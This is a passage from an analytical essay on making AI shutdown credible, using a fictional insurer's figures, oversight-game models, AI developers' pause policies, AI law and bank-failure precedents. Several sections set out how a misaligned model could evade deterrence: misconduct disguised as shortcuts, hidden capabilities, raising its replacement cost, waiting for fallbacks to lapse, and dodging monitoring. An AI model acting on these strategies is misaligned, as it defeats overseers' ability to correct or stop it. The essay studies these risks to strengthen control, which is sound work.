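Giving the overseer more information doesn't reliably help either. In a variant with three system versions, the AI asks about both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but the best policy is to ask about only one type when the person sees the full number. Letting the AI send a short message can also make it ask less. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always asking becomes an optimal policy again. Full reports from the model are therefore more useful to an overseer than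 a few summary indicators.

These results make alarms harder to interpret. If sound models sometimes bypass a check for good reasons and the insurer's monitoring flags them, f rises. If f doubles to 4%, the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour rises from 42% to 86% at the unprepared insurer and from 2.6% to 5.3% at the prepared one. The cost above which the threat is empty falls from $84m to about $46m. The insurer can limit the rise in f by agreeing in advance which actions the model may take alone, so that those actions no longer raise alarms.

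A misaligned model could exploit the same uncertainty by choosing misconduct that looks like a sensible shortcut. If this halved d to 40%, the misbehaviour rates would be the same as when f doubled. It would also make deterrence harder, because even shutting the model down after every alarm would deter misconduct only when the gain was below 38% of L.

An overseer that won't act may also stop receiving warnings. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has the same objective as its operator and is about to fetch an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grasp is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects to gain 49 by letting the robot continue, and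 would stop it only if the chance of a hazard were above 34%. If the operator doesn't treat a warning as evidence, giving one won't change this decision and will lower the payoff by 100, so the robot stays silent and probably topples the stack.

Tong proposes making the warning credible. If it is common knowledge that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator stops it at once. A fallback would also work. Suppose a worker could fetch the item safely, for a benefit of 215. The operator would then stop the robot whenever the chance of a hazard exceeded 17%, so the robot would have a reason to warn the operator. Tong's "off" rejects one action and leaves the robot in service, but the same reasoning suggests that a sound claims model would report its uncertainty more often to an insurer that could act on those reports without much loss.

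The threat can also suppress information if the overseer ties it to capability rather than misconduct. In another of Mohseni's models, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, whether aligned or not. Tests then no longer reveal which AIs are capable, and concealment is not evidence of misalignment. Cheaper shutdown would make this worse, because people would be more willing to halt AIs. The insurer should therefore threaten to act only on misconduct, and avoid punishing an AI for revealing its abilities.

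### Models and vendors that make themselves indispensable

An overseer can lower C, but a model or its vendor may be able to raise it again. In the equilibrium, a misaligned model does no better when C is $40m than when it is $5m. Above $84m, it can misbehave without any risk of shutdown, so a model capable of planning would have a strong reason to raise C past that point. It would have to add $44m at the unprepared insurer and $79m at the prepared one. A vendor earns more from any increase in the cost of leaving, even one that leaves C below $84m.

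The insurer can respond by measuring C regularly and investigating any sharp rise. It can also refuse features that work with only one model. But a model that is good at its job will also become harder to replace, so a rise in C is weak evidence of bad intent.

Dependence can defeat even an AI that wants to be switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. Developers would make the off switch just hard enough to reach that only a dangerously capable AI could get to it. Such an AI would then switch itself off, while a weaker one would get on with its work. (The insurer's threat would be no deterrent here, since shutdown is what the AI wants.)

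Conitzer worries that the AI might fail to reach the switch for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finally finds a way to turn itself off. Going back to slightly weaker AIs might help. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, was what let the AI turn itself off, the older AIs might be able to do the same. Keeping a collection of similar models wouldn't protect against this common-cause failure, which strengthens the case for keeping a fallback that doesn't use AI.

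### Business lost to rivals

A fallback can let the insurer keep processing claims, but it can't stop customers from leaving for a competitor whose model is still running. If a shutdown costs either insurer another $10m in lost customers, C rises to $50m without preparation and $15m with it. The misbehaviour rate goes from 42% to 54% at the unprepared insurer and from 2.6% to 13% at the prepared one. The prepared insurer loses much of its relative advantage because that $10m is now two-thirds of its shutdown cost.

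For some organisations this could be most of C. An AI developer may be able to replace its best model with an older one within hours and still lose its lead. Conitzer fears that competing developers would respond to a self-shutdown by making the next version's shutdown switch harder to reach, and that each would accept a little more risk than the last.

Rules that bind every competitor can do more here than cheaper fallbacks, because they reduce the loss of customers to competitors, which an insurer can't do on its own. If a regulator stopped the same model at every insurer that used it, none of those insurers would lose customers to another. Firms using different models could still gain customers, and a regulator that feared for the whole industry might hesitate longer than a single firm would.

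### Needless and abusive shutdowns

A high shutdown cost at least makes people think before they shut a system down. If shutdown is cheap, a nervous manager may order it after every odd result, or a customer may threaten withdrawal to get a better price. The overseer may not even bear the main cost, as when the US government suspended Fable 5.

Careless shutdowns weaken deterrence, which depends on the difference between a model's chance of shutdown when it misbehaves and when it behaves. If the insurer switched the model off at random in half of all periods, that difference would halve.

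It also gives a sound AI less reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can work out what to do, but the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. In their model, the AI has less incentive to leave the switch enabled as the human makes more mistakes, and more incentive as the AI becomes less certain of what the human wants.

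The insurer can discourage misuse without making shutdown expensive for the organisation. It could let a duty manager stop the model at once, but require written reasons within a day and have someone outside the claims department review them. It could also compensate the vendor for shutdowns that prove baseless. These safeguards should come after the shutdown, because a long approval process would add to the delay in a real emergency. Some needless shutdowns are tolerable, since eight at the prepared insurer would cost no more than one at the unprepared insurer.

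### A model that waits

A misaligned model could behave well until the insurer's fallback has deteriorated. If managers dismiss the adjusters and let the standby model lapse, C rises from $5m back to $40m, and the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour rises from 2.6% to 42%, although the model itself hasn't changed. A model that handles the company's email might receive news of the dismissals before the board does. It could also time its misbehaviour for an outage at the standby's vendor.

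In von Stengel's inspection game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the inspectee can count them. Once they run out, the inspectee violates in each remaining period until it has committed all the violations it intended. An insurer that budgets for two shutdowns a year is in a similar position if two false alarms use up the money by March.

The insurer can make waiting less rewarding by rehearsing at unannounced times, topping up its budget after each shutdown, and keeping information about the fallback out of the model's reach. It can also replace its models regularly, so that none can wait long. But if the retirement date is fixed, a model has less to lose as the date approaches. Suppose the insurer plans to use a model for two years, and L shrinks in proportion to the time left. If g stays constant at a fifth of the original L, even a certain shutdown at every alarm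 stops deterring the model about five months before the end. The insurer should therefore choose retirement dates that the model can't predict, and watch most closely any model that has learned its date.

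## What the record of promises and prepared exits shows

The argument for making shutdown less disruptive, rather than relying on a promise to shut down, has so far rested on an example of an insurer with invented figures. The closest real evidence comes from AI developers' promises to pause and from governments' efforts to limit the damage when a bank fails.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes caused by its models. The plan sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were no longer adequate for its models. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's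 support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not justify releasing one of its own, and that it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. But Anthropic's board could amend the whole policy.

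The promise was much weaker for models already in use, which are harder to stop because customers depend on them. If one turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop adding customers and check whether any existing use was an emergency. Even in an emergency, it planned to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, and it expected that most cases would not require withdrawing the model.

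By May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic had promised more but had also expanded the escape clause. It said it would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if no quicker fix made it safe enough, and would run exercises to prepare for such incidents. It also said it would delete a model's weights if it could not protect them, which is hard to reconcile with its promise six months later to preserve the weights of every model it had released.

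| Version | What Anthropic promised | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same, and to replace a deployed model if nothing else made it safe | A rival passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Losing the lead, or one relevant rival without strong safeguards |

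Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following them alone, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy's list of governance measures also no longer includes the commitment to run exercises.

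In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to keep. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research institute RAND, for example, had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

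Anthropic's old policy worked while it was affordable. The company activated the third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it describes as a reasonable cost. The next levels looked far more expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He saw no way to meet the expected security standard in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business about as severely.

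This is the flood-plain problem, except that Anthropic changed the rule before the danger it was meant for arrived. Someone who expects a promise to become burdensome has good reason to withdraw it early, before there is any alarm to make the withdrawal look reckless. Counting only broken promises will therefore understate how often promises fail, so the count also has to include promises that their makers rewrote.

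### The argument over dropping it

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reached a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first, because a promise to pause had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high but justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

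They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. But they noted that the company would still largely be assessing itself.

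Other critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Karnofsky concedes that this impression was easy to get and was Anthropic's responsibility. But he argues that rigid commitments can do harm, because nobody can foresee which safeguards will matter in two years, and because staff who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording and neglect its purpose. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards faster.

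An expensive promise can also bias the evidence that is supposed to trigger it. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's own arguments was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Similarly, if a suspicion of 1% committed the fictional insurer to a $40m shutdown, its analysts would feel some pressure to report 0.9%, though analysts at the prepared insurer would feel less of that pressure.

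Karnofsky's case against badly chosen rules is good, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe Anthropic will stop when stopping is expensive. The later versions of the company's policy don't add much. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies.

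According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had twice interrupted its own work. In February it rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and in April it froze some of its training environments. So a developer may stop without having promised to, at least when the interruption is limited. But Anthropic told nobody at the time, and a secret pause can't show rivals or governments that the danger is serious.

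Other developers have also made their safety commitments conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

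OpenAI's policy came close to a test in August 2026. The framework commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. *The Law of Stop* reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, confined the model to isolated test environments, and continued developing it. This may have been a sensible response to uncertain evidence. It also shows how much it matters whether a company must act once it can no longer rule out a danger, or only once it confirms one.

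### What the law requires

A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez examines forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and corporate policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of these provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The other four provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a violation.

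The best-known provision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. No public authority can press the button. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but lets that organisation decide whether there is such a reason.

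Article 14 guarantees that an overseer can stop a system, but does little to make the overseer willing to. The unprepared insurer could comply fully and still leave its model on at a suspicion of 5%. A duty to suspend gives the insurer a legal reason to act, but it would still judge its own risk, and it would stand to gain $15m by judging leniently.

The Act gives the European Commission more power over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company that earns most of its revenue from one model could well lose less money by paying the fine than by withdrawing the model.

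The disruption a shutdown would cause can also be grounds for an exception. South Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the recipient may refuse for good cause, which a hospital with no fallback would probably have. California's legislature addressed disruption explicitly in a 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it.

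### Outside authorities, automatic triggers and joint pledges

An outside authority doesn't usually lose income when it orders a shutdown, so it may act where the owner would not. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. In 972 of the incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm, although a way to stop it was available in 340 of them. Courts and government bodies were responsible for 99 of the 241 stops, and built-in technical stops for only 32.

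These figures exaggerate how rarely people intervene, because incident databases seldom include stops that prevented all harm. The two language models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of cases. Perez did not record why people left available stops unused, so cost is only one possible explanation. But the stops that did happen usually depended on an institution with the power to order them. In 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, and airlines bore most of the disruption.

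An authority that doesn't bear the losses from a shutdown can also act too readily, as Anthropic thought the government did when it suspended Fable 5. An authority also needs evidence, and Perez found that under almost every regulatory instrument, the evidence comes from the company being regulated.

Automatic triggers are meant to take the shutdown decision away from people who would rather not make it. Under one proposal, AI chips would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their licence. Inaction would then cause a shutdown, whereas today it leaves the model running. This would help against inattention and delay, and it would oblige the developer to keep supplying evidence. But somebody would still have to decide whether to renew. If the unprepared insurer's licence came up for renewal at a suspicion of 5%, refusing it would cost $40m, the same as ordering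 a shutdown. A regulator unwilling to order the shutdown would probably also be unwilling to refuse the renewal.

Joint pledges address the problem that a developer loses ground to rivals while it waits, which no fallback can prevent. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to delay or withhold models in some circumstances, but nothing compels them to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits. It doesn't provide for halting a system, and the president described it as "morally binding".

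Perez compares such voluntary cooperation to the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have left. Anthropic's current promise to delay if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards has a similar weakness. It applies only if there is strong evidence about every rival, so a single secretive one is enough to release Anthropic from it.

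Independent observers would make pledges like these easier to trust. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the access of an employee and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. But the evaluators' rights would depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate, and the right to report that a company ought to stop would not give them the power to stop it.

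### How governments prepare for a bank to fail

Governments struggled to make believable threats long before AI. They want lenders to believe that the government will let a badly run bank fail, because lenders who expect a rescue charge too little for the bank's risks, and the bank then takes more risks. But when a large bank collapses, its customers can't make payments and other banks may collapse too, so a rescue usually looks better when the time comes. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The next day, as panic spread, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG.

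After the crisis, governments tried to make bank failures less destructive. Large banks must now help authorities prepare a resolution plan, which identifies the services that must continue if the bank fails, the parts that could be sold or closed, and the staff, computer systems and cash needed in the meantime. The largest banks must also issue loss-absorbing debt, which is bonds that authorities can cancel or turn into shares when the bank fails.

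Suppose a bank has assets of $100bn, funded by $87bn of deposits, $8bn of these bonds and $5bn from shareholders. It then loses $7bn. The authorities wipe out the shareholders' $5bn, cancel $2bn of the bonds and turn the other $6bn into new shares. The bank can reopen on Monday with assets of $93bn and deposits of $87bn, at no cost to depositors or taxpayers. The international standard now requires the largest global banks to hold capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets.

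The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that large banks had become safer and easier to wind down. It also found that lenders still charged these banks less interest because they expected a rescue, though the discount had shrunk since the crisis. Obstacles to winding banks down remained, and some governments had continued to support failing banks.

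The smaller discount is useful evidence because lenders were betting their own money on what governments would do. But the reforms also made banks less likely to fail, which alone would make an expected rescue worth less. We can't tell from the discount how much of the change came from a more believable threat.

### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Credit Suisse was the first of the world's largest banks to fail after the reforms. In March 2023 its customers were withdrawing money so fast that it could not have lasted much longer. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan, and the bank had enough loss-absorbing debt to carry it out. On 19 March the authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. The central bank supported the sale with large emergency loans, and the government provided a guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses.

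The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the plan had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. No country had used such a plan on a bank that size, and investors were already nervous after bank failures in the United States. The Financial Stability Board later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

The deal still differed from the rescues of 2008 because investors took large losses. Credit Suisse's shareholders received only about 3 billion francs, and the Swiss regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed. UBS gave up the government guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. Preparing a plan may have helped the authorities impose these losses, since it gave them an alternative if the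 sale fell through, but it did not make them willing to use the plan.

Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Customers withdrew $42bn on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. By law, the uninsured customers could have lost money, but two days after the closure the government guaranteed all their deposits because it feared that customers of other banks would panic.

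The authorities shut Silicon Valley Bank down quickly but were unwilling to let its depositors take losses. The bank was too small for the rules on loss-absorbing debt, and it had filed its first resolution plan only three months before it failed. Regulators had not expected its failure to be dangerous, so they had concentrated their preparations on other banks.

Regulators do carry out the threat to close small banks. Nearly 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, usually looked for a buyer in secret, took over the bank on a Friday and had its branches open under the new owner by Monday. A 1991 law requires regulators to act, generally within 90 days, once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets. The rule worked together with a way to close banks that caused little disruption, but it often took effect late because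 a bank's reported capital tends to fall only after the bank is already in serious trouble.

### What carries over to deployed AI

Pausing development is very different from switching off a model that people are using. During a pause, customers keep the models they have, as Anthropic planned in 2023, and the main harm is that the developer falls behind its rivals. The end of Anthropic's promise is therefore better evidence about competing developers than about an insurer, for which the main harm of a shutdown is unprocessed claims. It is also only one policy at one company, and Anthropic never reached the point where keeping the promise would have required a long pause.

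Banks differ from AI models in other ways. A bank that runs out of cash forces a decision by Monday morning, while a 5% suspicion of misalignment could last for months, letting the overseer keep postponing a decision. Bank failures also spread through panic among depositors. Withdrawing a model could overload its competitors, but customers have no comparable reason to abandon every other model at once, unless they suspect that the others share the fault. The evidence on large banks is also limited, because only one of the world's largest has failed since the reforms. The hundreds of small bank closures are a much better sample, but they cost little partly because of the banks' size.

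Some of the lessons depend only on how people behave when stopping would cause large losses, so they should apply to AI too. One is that decision-makers look for a less drastic option than the exit they prepared. The Swiss found a buyer, OpenAI isolated Astra, and Anthropic's first policy planned extra safeguards for deployed models before any withdrawal.

The insurer would have such options too. Suppose it could add monitoring for $1m and believed that this would halve the harm from a misaligned model. At a suspicion of p, monitoring would cost it $1m + p × $250m on average. A shutdown is better only if C is lower than that:

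| Fictional insurer | Threshold if the only choice is on or off | Threshold if monitoring is an option |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared (C = $40m) | 8% | 15.6% |
| Prepared (C = $5m) | 1% | 1.6% |

If monitoring halves the harm, the insurer is right to prefer it below these levels. But it is easy to inflate the estimate of how much monitoring helps when the alternative costs $40m, and a misaligned model may know how to avoid the monitoring. So before any alarm, the insurer should decide which partial measures it would accept and what evidence would show that they work.

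Credit Suisse also shows why a plan needs testing under the conditions in which it would be used. Swiss authorities had to judge theirs during a wider panic. An insurer that tests its standby system when demand is low learns little about how it would perform when thousands of other customers are switching to the same vendor.

The small American banks are the most encouraging precedent, because the people who closed them had done it many times and knew roughly what it would cost. An organisation with many AI deployments could gain similar experience by withdrawing small ones whenever there is reasonable doubt about them. But the cost may not grow in proportion to size. Silicon Valley Bank was far smaller than Credit Suisse, yet its failure alarmed the US government enough that it guaranteed the bank's uninsured deposits.
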